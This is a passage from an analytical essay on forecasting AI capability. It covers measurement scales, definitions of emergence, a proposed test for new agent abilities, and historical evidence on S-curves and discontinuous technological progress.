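Two of the four meanings, a jump over time and a jump with size, require comparing how large improvements are. Lewis argues that nobody can do this for AI capability because it has no good vertical axis. Such an axis would need an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks don't form an interval scale, since someone who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better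 at it than someone who scores 4, but it would be odd to conclude that the first person is 50% better.

Benchmarks have the same problem, and combining them doesn't remove it. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index based on the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1. The curve determines how much each gain in score is worth. With α set to 1, going from 50% to 88% counts as about 2 units of capability, and going from 88% to 98% counts as nearly as much. With a straight line in place of the curve, the second gain would be only about a quarter of the first. Lewis points out that a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, fits the benchmark data about equally well.

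Lewis thinks this choice makes little difference to the broad shape of the index. The larger worry is that the tests change along with the models. The index appears to speed up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but testers also introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at that time. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from giving reasoning models more reasoning tests, although Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

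An early version of the index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many users had the opposite impression. If the index's units are partly a product of its formula, neither index scores nor users' impressions are enough to determine which step was larger. Expressing a step in years of earlier progress doesn't help much, because one still has to choose the scale on which to extend the old trend.

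Rankings remain valid when a scale is stretched or squeezed, because the order of the points doesn't change. Rankings from different measures also agree fairly well in practice. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares Epoch AI's index with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and finds a rank correlation of 0.918 across 53 models. Statements about named tasks, such as "this agent fixed 40 of these 50 bugs", remain valid too, as do rough comparisons between very unequal gaps. Lewis's example is that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, even though democracy has no unit. The remaining two meanings of "new" are therefore easier to apply, because one can see that a shop has stopped checking its sums, or that a network has started using rotations, without knowing how much either improved.

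Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about finding a scale. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, they propose rating each task by the share p of the world's population that could do it, using level = −log_B(p). With B = 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. The units have a clear meaning, but they measure how rare an ability is among people. Treating each step up as an equal gain in capability is still a convention, and the scale can't rate tasks that no human can do.

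### Whether human working time solves the problem

Working time looks like a better candidate because its units are equal and it has a true zero. METR uses it to measure an agent's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of capability, this 426-minute increase would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

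Measurement error accounts for some of this. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty. But any quantity that more than doubles in one step gives the same result, even when measured precisely. Counting doublings gives a more believable update of 1.3 units, but then the choice of units again depends on what seems believable.

Task length also depends on who does the task, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability, and cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's codebase. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems does not count as a 1,000-hour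 task, because many people could share the work.

Lewis's argument therefore still applies to human working time as a measure of capability in general. Working time does describe named tasks clearly. "This agent completes half of these software tasks, which took professionals about four hours each" means the same to everyone. However, an agent with an eight-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon, or able to automate twice as much work.

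### Emergence as a simpler internal description

Krakauer and colleagues draw on complexity science, the study of how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts. They would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system's parts become organised in a way that permits a new and simpler description. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking individual molecules. The equivalent in a neural network would be a few internal variables that explain its behaviour without the need to track individual parameters.

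For Krakauer and colleagues, a sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program may start working the moment someone adds its last missing part, and they do not count that as emergence. Good performance isn't enough either, because it may come from memorised examples or shortcuts. The network that adds by rotation seems to meet their main requirement, since five frequencies explain nearly all it does. But Krakauer and colleagues are reluctant to call a behaviour emergent when a system has been trained extensively and directly for it, and that network was trained only on addition.

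The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) proposes a weaker criterion in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. He considers the abilities of language models genuinely emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can practically derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. This criterion doesn't separate learning to add from memorising sums, because networks can spread memorised answers across many parts too. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found this kind of distributed memorisation in small models that learned four-digit addition from data containing some wrong answers. The models relied on their general mechanism for addition when reproducing the wrong answers, so a rule and a memory can both contribute to a single reply.

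Krakauer and colleagues' standard is stricter than forecasting requires. Someone who wants to know whether agents will soon run software projects mainly cares whether the projects get finished. An agent that finished them using a vast collection of special-purpose tricks would affect programmers' jobs just as much as one with an elegant model of the work. The standard is also hard to apply. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual analysis for one tiny network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated tracking a mechanism as it forms. Researchers typically have to understand the finished mechanism before they can look for its beginnings, so the technique gives little advance warning.

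The internal method still matters to forecasters predicting results on untried tasks, because a system that only looks up stored answers fails on any sum it hasn't stored. But Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of which tasks language models will master through scaling alone and which require a change in internal structure. They explain what a new kind of capability would be, but leave open whether scaling can produce it.

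### A working test for agents

Forecasters need a definition they can apply from outside. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as an underlying property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. *Position* (2025) warns that different theories of capability lead to scores that are not directly comparable, and recommends that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean.

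With agents, the main difficulty is to separate a new ability from greater reliability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61%. The second agent may be useful where the first was not, but it has only made fewer slips. An agent that notices its mistakes and repairs them can do something else. The following test would count an agentic capability as new only if all four conditions hold:

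1. **Advance notice.** Before running the new agent, testers name the ability, the family of tasks, the tools and budget, and the success rate that would make the agent useful.
2. **Earlier failure.** With the same tools and at least the same budget, earlier agents finish fewer than 5% of the tasks, although they can do most of the separate steps.
3. **Fresh tasks.** The new agent reaches the chosen success rate on tasks written after its training ended, including some that are longer than the published examples or arranged differently.
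4. **Interference.** The new agent still reaches that rate when testers create an obstacle that it can overcome only by using the named ability, and earlier agents do not.

The 5% limit is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance prevents anyone from moving it later. The obstacle depends on the ability being tested. For error recovery, testers can plant a mistake halfway through the task, so that an agent that can only avoid its own mistakes will fail. For planning, they can take away a tool that the obvious plan requires. For learning from experience, they can let the agent practise on related tasks and compare it with a copy that has not practised.

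The test doesn't measure how developers built an agent, so a pass alone doesn't settle the dispute about paradigms. If they only added computation, data or parameters, the result is a counterexample to the claim that new kinds of capability require a successor paradigm. If they also changed the architecture or the training method, someone would have to scale up the older system and retest it to find out whether the change was necessary.

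## Whether technologies follow S-curves and stop improving

The historical argument against scaling rests on the assumption that every paradigm follows an S-curve. Managers have used S-curves since the 1980s to decide when to give up on an old technology. If the curve is reliable, a forecaster who sees progress slowing can conclude that the technology has little room left to improve. Researchers have compared the curve with the records of lamps, printers, batteries, disk drives and chip-making machines, and found that it fits past progress much better than it predicts future progress.

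### Foster's curve

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve in his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains the reasoning behind it. When a technology is new, engineers don't know which designs will work, so they spend much of their effort on experiments that fail. What they learn eventually lets them concentrate on the promising designs, and each unit of effort then brings much more improvement. Later they run out of good ideas or reach limits in the design or in nature, and the returns to effort fall.

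Foster drew such curves for artificial hearts, polymers and tyre cords, and used them to make forecasts. Because improvement per unit of effort was changing in DRAM, a type of computer memory chip, Foster predicted that competitive advantage would shift from memory makers to software companies. Gans and colleagues count this forecast as a success.

The horizontal axis of Foster's curve is effort, such as money or working hours spent on research. Many later researchers used calendar time instead, because it is hard to add up the effort of dozens of competing firms. The two versions have the same shape only if effort grows steadily. If half the engineers leave to work on a rival technology, yearly progress slows even if the rest achieve as much per hour as before.

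### Why early progress doesn't reveal the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

P(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here P is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is nearly the same as plain exponential growth:

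E(t) = L · exp(k(t − t₀))

Dividing the first formula by the second gives P/E = 1 − P/L, so the logistic lies below its matching exponential by the fraction P/L. The gap is 1% at a hundredth of the ceiling and still only 10% at a tenth of the ceiling.

This makes the ceiling very hard to estimate from early data. In the exponential, L and t₀ appear only in the product L · exp(−kt₀), so a ceiling ten times as high with a later midpoint gives the same early curve. Suppose two technologies start at a performance of about 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. After three years they reach 7.4 and 7.9, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years they reach 91 and 506.

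The growth rate doesn't help much in detecting a ceiling early. On a logistic S-curve it equals k(1 − P/L), where P is the current level, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when P is far below L. If the doubling time starts at 12 months, it has lengthened to only a little over 13 when P reaches a tenth of L.

Even after improvement has clearly slowed, the estimated ceiling depends on which S-shaped formula the forecaster chose. Yearly improvement peaks at half the ceiling on a logistic curve and at about 37% of the ceiling on a Gompertz curve, another S-shape that forecasters often use. If yearly improvement peaks when performance is 100, a forecaster would predict a ceiling of 200 with the logistic curve and about 270 with the Gompertz curve.

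### How past technologies improved

Sood and Tellis (2005) looked for S-curves in the records of 14 technologies from four markets. They found long periods with no improvement, interrupted by sharp jumps, rather than the single S-shaped rise that the theory implies for each technology. For example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, but after almost 20 years they improved enough to retake the lead. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve during that plateau would probably have concluded that the technology had stopped improving for good.

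*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model based on this pattern, called Step And Wait. The model forecasts a flat line with occasional jumps, estimating the usual size of a technology's improvements and the usual time between them. When the technology's own record is short, the model also draws on the records of other technologies.

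They compared the model with eight other methods on 25 technologies from six markets, with 804 technology-years of data. For each year they recorded the best product on sale by a single measure, such as lumens of light per watt for lamps. They fitted every model to the earlier years and then forecast the last five. In a second round, most of the models could also use information including the technology's age, its earlier steps and the number of competing technologies.

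| Method | Path it assumes | Median error, performance data only | Median error, with additional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Flat with jumps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Irregular jumps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | Irregular jumps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
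| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | No fixed shape | – | 0.55 |

The errors are in natural-log units, so 0.20 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.45 means a factor of about 1.6. Step And Wait did best, but assuming no change also beat all three S-curves when the models had only performance data. Five years is a short time for many of these technologies. In five of the 25 cases Step And Wait had an error of zero, presumably because the best product on sale didn't change and the model had predicted a wait.

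The comparison is therefore better evidence about the next few years than about eventual limits. It may also exaggerate the jumps, since gradual laboratory improvements enter the data all at once when a company releases a better product. With the additional information, the logistic S-curve was still best or joint best for five technologies, compared with ten for Step And Wait. When Sood and colleagues measured errors as percentages, Step And Wait only tied with the logistic, Gompertz and exponential models.

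Sood and colleagues also have more direct evidence on whether technologies slow as they age. If technologies generally did, we would expect later steps to be smaller or the waits between them longer. The researchers estimated that each earlier step made the next one about 1% smaller, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and made the next wait about 6% shorter. These are averages with other factors held constant, so some technologies may well have slowed, but the estimates don't suggest that technologies generally do.

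Smooth exponential growth also did badly. In these data, magnetic storage took 28 months to double in density, compared with 13 months under a popular rule. For LED lamps, all eight models that used the additional information were off by a factor of three or more on average.

### A limit derived from physics

*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examines a case where engineers tried to calculate a technology's ceiling directly from the physics, which one could argue is less crude than fitting curves. The technology was optical lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips. A machine called an aligner projects light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material, the resist. Finer patterns make smaller circuits, which run faster and cooler. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on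 every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986.

In the late 1970s, experts expected optical lithography to stop improving at a feature size of about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They relied on a standard formula for the smallest detail, R, that an aligner can print:

R = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of the size of the lens) and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens, the resist and other details of the process. The experts took 0.24 microns as the shortest practical wavelength, 1.0 as k₁ and 0.167 as the largest usable aperture. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives 1.44 microns.

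The figure for the aperture came partly from the need to keep the image in focus. A larger lens prints finer detail, but the image stays sharp over a smaller depth:

D = 0.5 · λ / NA²

Chipmakers at the time wanted this depth to be three times the size of the smallest detail. With k₁ at 1.0, that means 0.5 · λ / NA² = 3 · λ / NA, so the aperture can't exceed 0.5/3, or 0.167. The mirror-based lenses then in use were also very difficult to build with larger apertures.

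Both formulas were correct, but the numbers that the experts put into them changed:

- **Lenses.** Aligners with refractive lenses, which focus light by bending it through glass, came onto the market in 1978. Nikon and Canon then made breakthroughs in designing and manufacturing these lenses, and apertures rose to 0.43.
- **Focus.** Chipmakers put more work into controlling focus and learned to manage with a depth equal to the smallest detail instead of three times as large. This allowed apertures of up to 0.5, which at a wavelength of 0.24 microns gives a limit of 0.48 microns.
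- **Resists and process control.** Improvements here lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in more controlled conditions.

By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, and the industry passed that as well. Resor wrote in the trade press that a later industry plan, in which optical lithography would become obsolete before features reached 0.10 microns, hadn't lasted long. The trade site SemiWiki reports that optical lithography went on to produce the 14-nanometre generation of chips, although such names no longer correspond to the size of any one feature.

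Meanwhile, the technologies meant to replace optical lithography failed to do so. As Pease recounts, researchers had drawn lines narrower than 0.1 microns with electron beams in 1960, and several chipmakers spent many millions of dollars on electron-beam and X-ray lithography in the 1970s and 1980s. Both had better resolution than light, but fine electron beams were slow, and X-rays needed expensive sources and fragile masks. They also had to compete with optical lithography as it kept improving. The first X-ray aligners were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a replacement for optical aligners had to reach about 0.1 microns. Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

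Henderson also considers what people would have thought if X-ray lithography had replaced optical lithography on schedule. Historians could have written that optical lithography had reached a limit that anyone could have calculated in advance from the wavelength of light. Nobody would have found out that better lenses, focus and resists could take it much further. Some S-curves in the historical record may therefore end where they do because firms stopped trying to improve the technology.

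### Disk-drive makers that disagreed about the limit

Disk drives test this suspicion better, because different firms were improving the same components at the same time and some gave up on them earlier than others. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), the management scholar Clayton Christensen examined components such as the head, which reads and writes data on a drive's spinning disks. Many drives used heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. Manufacturers replaced these with thin-film heads, which they made using methods similar to chip-making.

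Across the industry, improvement in a component looked roughly like an S-curve, but individual firms plateaued at different levels. Some decided that the established components had little room left to improve and moved to new ones. Others kept refining the old components and got much more performance out of them. This suggests that physics alone did not set the plateau, because competent firms using the same component should then have levelled off at about the same point.

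Christensen suggested that the forecast may have caused the plateau. A firm that expects a component to mature moves its engineers to the replacement, and the old component stops improving because few people work on it. Henderson describes these predictions as self-fulfilling and thinks beliefs about limits influenced investment in lithography too. Christensen also found that firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones, which is evidence against Foster's advice to switch early.

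Gans and colleagues generalise the idea, arguing that a technology has a range of possible S-curves and that a company's choices determine which one it follows. A company that starts exploiting its first workable design gets results sooner, but its technology tends to level off at a lower performance. They illustrate this with two electric-car companies that relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around swapping existing batteries at service stations, while Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept developing the technology. Better Place went into liquidation in 2013. The example is not very strong, though, because Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and may have failed for lack of customers, regardless of how its batteries developed.

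In one experiment, participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could try different locations, recipes and prices. Some received pay based on their profits throughout, and others on their profits in the second half only. About 40% of the first group found the best location, compared with 80% of the second. People with a reason to earn money immediately often settled for a worse location.

### Technologies that did stall

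Some technologies do run into physical limits, as the incandescent lamp did. It went on sale in 1879, and Sood and colleagues estimate that its typical improvement was about 12% and that improvements came nearly 20 years apart on average. A glowing filament gives off most of its energy as heat, and a hotter one, which would turn more of the energy into light, burns out sooner. For LEDs, which produce light in a different way, Sood and colleagues estimate a typical improvement of about 40% every three and a half years.

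This case fits the critics' argument well. Generations of engineers worked on the filament, but the large gains in efficiency came from other kinds of lamp. The filament's ceiling was far below the limit for electric lighting as a whole. By the definition of the lumen, no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, and ordinary incandescent bulbs never exceeded a few per cent of that.

A defender of S-curves can also argue that trends that look smooth contain many S-curves. Suppose engineers introduce a new component every five years, and each component follows its own S-curve to a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If overall performance is the sum of the components' contributions, it rises tenfold every five years as long as new components keep arriving, even though each component saturates. Optical lithography improved somewhat like this, through successive lens designs, light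 sources and resists.

Whether this supports the critics' premise depends on how broadly they define a paradigm. If every new lens counts as one, paradigms do saturate and progress does need successors. But engineers already working on optical lithography produced those successors every few years, without having to wait for X-rays. If optical lithography as a whole is the paradigm, its limit was far beyond where experts repeatedly placed it. Chipmakers did eventually replace it for the finest layers of leading chips, when in about 2019 they began using extreme-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. Experts had first predicted the end of optical lithography some forty years earlier.

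### What a forecaster can infer from a slowdown

A slowdown makes it more likely that a technology is near its limit, but how much more likely depends first on how regularly the technology has improved before. Sood and colleagues estimate that LCD screens went 3.3 years on average between improvements. If the next improvement is equally likely to come at any moment, about 40% of gaps will last three years or more, so a three-year plateau is very weak evidence of a limit. Fewer than 3% will last twelve years, so after a plateau that long a forecaster should look for an explanation other than chance.

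A technology may stop improving because people have stopped working on it. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, as one would expect if the competitors drew away money and researchers. A forecaster should therefore check whether research on a technology has continued at the same pace before concluding that it is exhausted. If several well-funded groups keep trying different approaches and all stop improving at about the same level, that is much stronger evidence of a real limit than a plateau alone.

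Competition sometimes ends a plateau. Gas lighting seemed mature until Edison's electric lamp threatened it. The industry then developed a glowing mantle that made gas lamps nearly three times as efficient. The speed of hot-metal typesetting machines rose quickly after 1886, stayed at roughly 10,000 characters an hour for decades, and began to climb again around 1960.

A calculated limit on a technology's performance may depend on numbers that people can change, so it helps to check which numbers went into it. In lithography, experts treated chipmakers' habit of wanting a generous depth of focus as if it were a law of optics. Engineers had fewer ways around the limit on the filament lamp, because its losses come from the way a hot object gives off light.

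The premise that every paradigm follows an S-curve is therefore too strong. Past technologies support the weaker claim that each has some limit, which may be decades away. People who fit S-curves to the progress of AI agents have the same difficulty locating the limit.

Steady exponential progress doesn't show that a technology's ceiling is far away either. When performance is at a tenth of the ceiling and still doubling about once a year, its growth looks almost exactly like growth that could continue for decades. But extrapolating that exponential trend would put performance above the ceiling in just over three years.

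## Whether past leaps came from new technologies or from larger old ones

Critics of scaling say new kinds of capability come only with a successor technology. If they are right, past leaps in performance should have followed new technologies, while larger versions of old ones should have brought steady gains. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected the most detailed evidence on such leaps. A leap in performance isn't always a new kind of capability, but the two can occur together. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, carried messages far faster than any ship and let people in London and New York exchange news without waiting for one to cross.

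### Measuring a leap in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures how early an advance came compared with the previous trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. In general,

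d = (P₁ − P₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

where P₀ and P₁ are the old and new records, t₀ and t₁ are their dates, and r is the earlier rate of progress per year. If the trend grew by a constant percentage, one uses the logarithms of P₀ and P₁ instead. AI Impacts counts a result of ten years or more as a discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more as a large discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity robust if, in the researchers' judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

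Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a technology that does not improve for decades and then catches up with its old trend shows no discontinuity. Some of the jumps that Sood and colleagues found in lamps and printers might therefore not count as discontinuities.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

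- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin

By a rough count, six of these relied on a principle or class of material that was new to the task: the two cables, the flight, the bomb, the missile and the superconductor. The pyramid, the ship, the bridge and the gun were larger or more extreme versions of something familiar. So more of the clearest leaps came from new technologies than from larger old ones.

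The way AI Impacts (2019) selected trends limits what anyone can conclude from these totals. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They chose trends because they looked discontinuous, so the sample contains far more leaps than a random one would.

### Cases with and without a new principle

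The table sorts seven cases by whether the technology used a new principle and whether it produced a discontinuity of at least ten years.

| | Discontinuity | No discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| **New principle** | First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 (2,085 years); nuclear weapons, 1945 (about 7,000 years) | Optical fibre in telecommunications; AlexNet in image recognition, 2012 (3 to 6 years) |
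| **Familiar principle** | Great Eastern, 1858 (about 400 years); Eiffel Tower, 1889 (about 10,000 years) | Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 (4 years at most) |

Before 1858, a message from New York took more than a week to reach London by ship. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that speed, Grace notes, a ship would still have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. The discontinuity of 2,085 years applies to a 140-character message.

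Nuclear weapons released energy from the atomic nucleus instead of from chemical bonds. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive energy. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

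The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. Its size helped because doubling every dimension of a steamship lets the hull hold eight times as much coal, while water resistance at a given speed rises only about fourfold. The larger ship can therefore go roughly twice as far, and may complete a voyage that the smaller one could not make without refuelling. But the Great Eastern never attracted enough passengers for the route to the Far East. It lost money for years and was later used to lay telegraph cables, including the successful Atlantic cable of 1866.

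Optical fibre carries pulses of light instead of electrical signals. Engineers compare cables by multiplying the data rate by the distance a signal can travel before a repeater has to boost it. The best coaxial system of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second, with repeaters about 1 kilometre apart. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits a second, but its repeaters could be up to 10 kilometres apart. By this measure, fibre started with less than a twofold advantage (450 against 274).

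AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no discontinuity for fibre on the best-fitting curve, where the growth rate keeps rising. On a trend with constant percentage growth, fibre would have been 27 years early. AI Impacts has since warned that this analysis contains uncorrected errors, but thinks the overall conclusion is probably unaffected.

AlexNet was a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. According to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025), the winners of the previous two contests had used support vector machines, an older method that draws a boundary between categories. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and then to 16.4% with AlexNet. At the earlier rate, the last drop of 9.4 percentage points would have taken nearly four years instead of one, so AlexNet came about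 three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that it came four years early if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six years early if measured by the reciprocal.

Chess programs improved more steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays the programs against one another. It finds only one notable jump, in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. That year the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time.

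### How the choice of trend changes the result

If ships grow by a constant percentage each year, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. It had roughly six times the capacity of the large warships AI Impacts used for comparison, and a sixfold increase takes more than four centuries at the implied growth rate of about 0.4% a year.

But those warships had been growing faster and faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports that a hyperbola fits their tonnage T well:

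T = (1 / (k(1869 − y)))^(1/3)

Here y is the year and k is a constant. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was only 11 years ahead of this curve. But no ship launched that year could have been further ahead, however large, because the curve reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869. Actual ships soon fell far behind the curve, and about forty years passed before anyone built a ship longer than the Great Eastern. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate investigation, measures length instead of weight and puts the same ship about 40 years ahead.

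The 10,000-year figure for the Eiffel Tower is even less secure, and AI Impacts doesn't include the tower among its ten clearest events. The figure is so large because the record for the tallest structure ever built had hardly changed since the pyramids, which made the earlier rate of progress tiny. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* also tracks the tallest freestanding structure standing at each date. That record rose from 147 metres in 1874 to 169 metres in 1884, or 2.2 metres a year. At this rate, the tower's extra 131 metres would have taken 59 years, but it was built five years after the previous record, so it was 54 years early.

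Rapid earlier progress makes a discontinuity harder to achieve. Even a program that labelled every photograph correctly in 2012 would not have counted as one on raw error rates. The error rate had been 25.8% a year earlier and was falling by 2.4 points a year, so eliminating all errors would have put the field 9.75 years ahead of the trend, just short of the ten years required. If AI is already improving quickly, it can therefore go through a major change of method without a ten-year discontinuity.

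### What counts as a new principle

Several cases in the table could go in the other row. Wooden ships were already near the size limit of their material. HMS Mersey, one of the two longest wooden warships in the Royal Navy, was 335 feet long, and the strain on the hull opened its seams. The Great Eastern was 692 feet long and had a double hull of iron. It floated and burned coal like earlier steamships, but nobody could have built a ship that size from wood. The Eiffel Tower was also made of iron, whereas the previous tallest structure, the Washington Monument, was made of stone.

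A critic could therefore fairly say that both leaps needed a new material. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the builders replaced a component and kept much of the rest. But if replacing a component is enough to make a successor, today's AI agents may already be successors to the models of a few years ago.

AlexNet could be reclassified from a new technology to a larger old one. Its method was new compared with those of the previous contest winners, but researchers had been training convolutional networks (neural networks that scan an image for local patterns) since the late 1980s. LeNet-5, a well-known one from 1998, had about 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had about 60 million. Compared with earlier neural networks, AlexNet was largely a scaled-up version of an old design, with some improvements and much more data. Whether its success supports the critics or the defenders of scaling therefore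 depends on which earlier system one compares it with.

The chess case depends on the period, because the ratings stop in 2018, before most leading programs adopted neural networks to evaluate positions. Chess programs also changed considerably between 1984 and 2018, so "familiar principle" here means only that most of them kept searching through moves and scoring the resulting positions.

### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

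In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts calculates that this was about 350 years ahead of the trend in transatlantic speeds.

The aeroplane itself had improved gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first powered aircraft could fly at about 30 mph in 1903, roughly the speed of the best liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required well over a thousand miles. Speed and range improved together over the next 16 years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could fly the whole way.

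The first intercontinental ballistic missile had a similar effect in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest point, it has to reach about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft of the time. Anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that weapon delivery times would drop abruptly once rockets could fly that far.

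These cases count against the premise that new kinds of capability come only with a successor. The aeroplane was a successor to the ship, but flying non-stop across an ocean was a new capability for aeroplanes that did not require a new kind of aeroplane. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified wartime bomber with extra fuel tanks. This worked because the obstacle was distance, which engineers could overcome gradually. Patel's sceptic was right that extra fuel cannot get an aeroplane to the moon. The dispute about AI agents is partly about whether a missing capability is more like crossing the Atlantic or reaching the moon.

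### How the turbojet replaced the propeller

The jet engine is a better example for the critics. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft as it spins. If the aircraft flies at 450 mph and the tip spins at 600 mph, the tip moves through the air at √(450² + 600²), or 750 mph, which is close to the speed of sound. Near that speed, drag rises sharply and the propeller wastes much of its power. Engineers can delay the problem with different blade shapes or slower rotation, but extra engine power doesn't remove it.

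In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant uses the turbojet as his main example of what he calls a presumptive anomaly. Propeller aircraft were still getting faster when a few engineers turned to jets. They had not seen propeller aircraft fail, but they inferred from aerodynamic theory that these would do badly at speeds nobody had yet reached, and that a gas turbine could do better. According to the encyclopedia article *Jet engine*, Frank Whittle, then a Royal Air Force cadet, submitted his ideas in 1928 and applied for a patent in 1930, but could not interest the British government. Hans von Ohain began separate work in Germany in 1935, and a Heinkel aircraft with his engine made the first turbojet flight in 1939.

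Sceptics of the jet engine also had calculations to support their view. Buckingham's *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, a study for the US Army in the early 1920s, found that at 250 mph a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine for the same useful work. Buckingham was right about the speeds expected at the time, and studied a simpler jet than Whittle's. Jets had an advantage only at higher speeds, so a comparison at the speeds of the day would have favoured more work on propellers.

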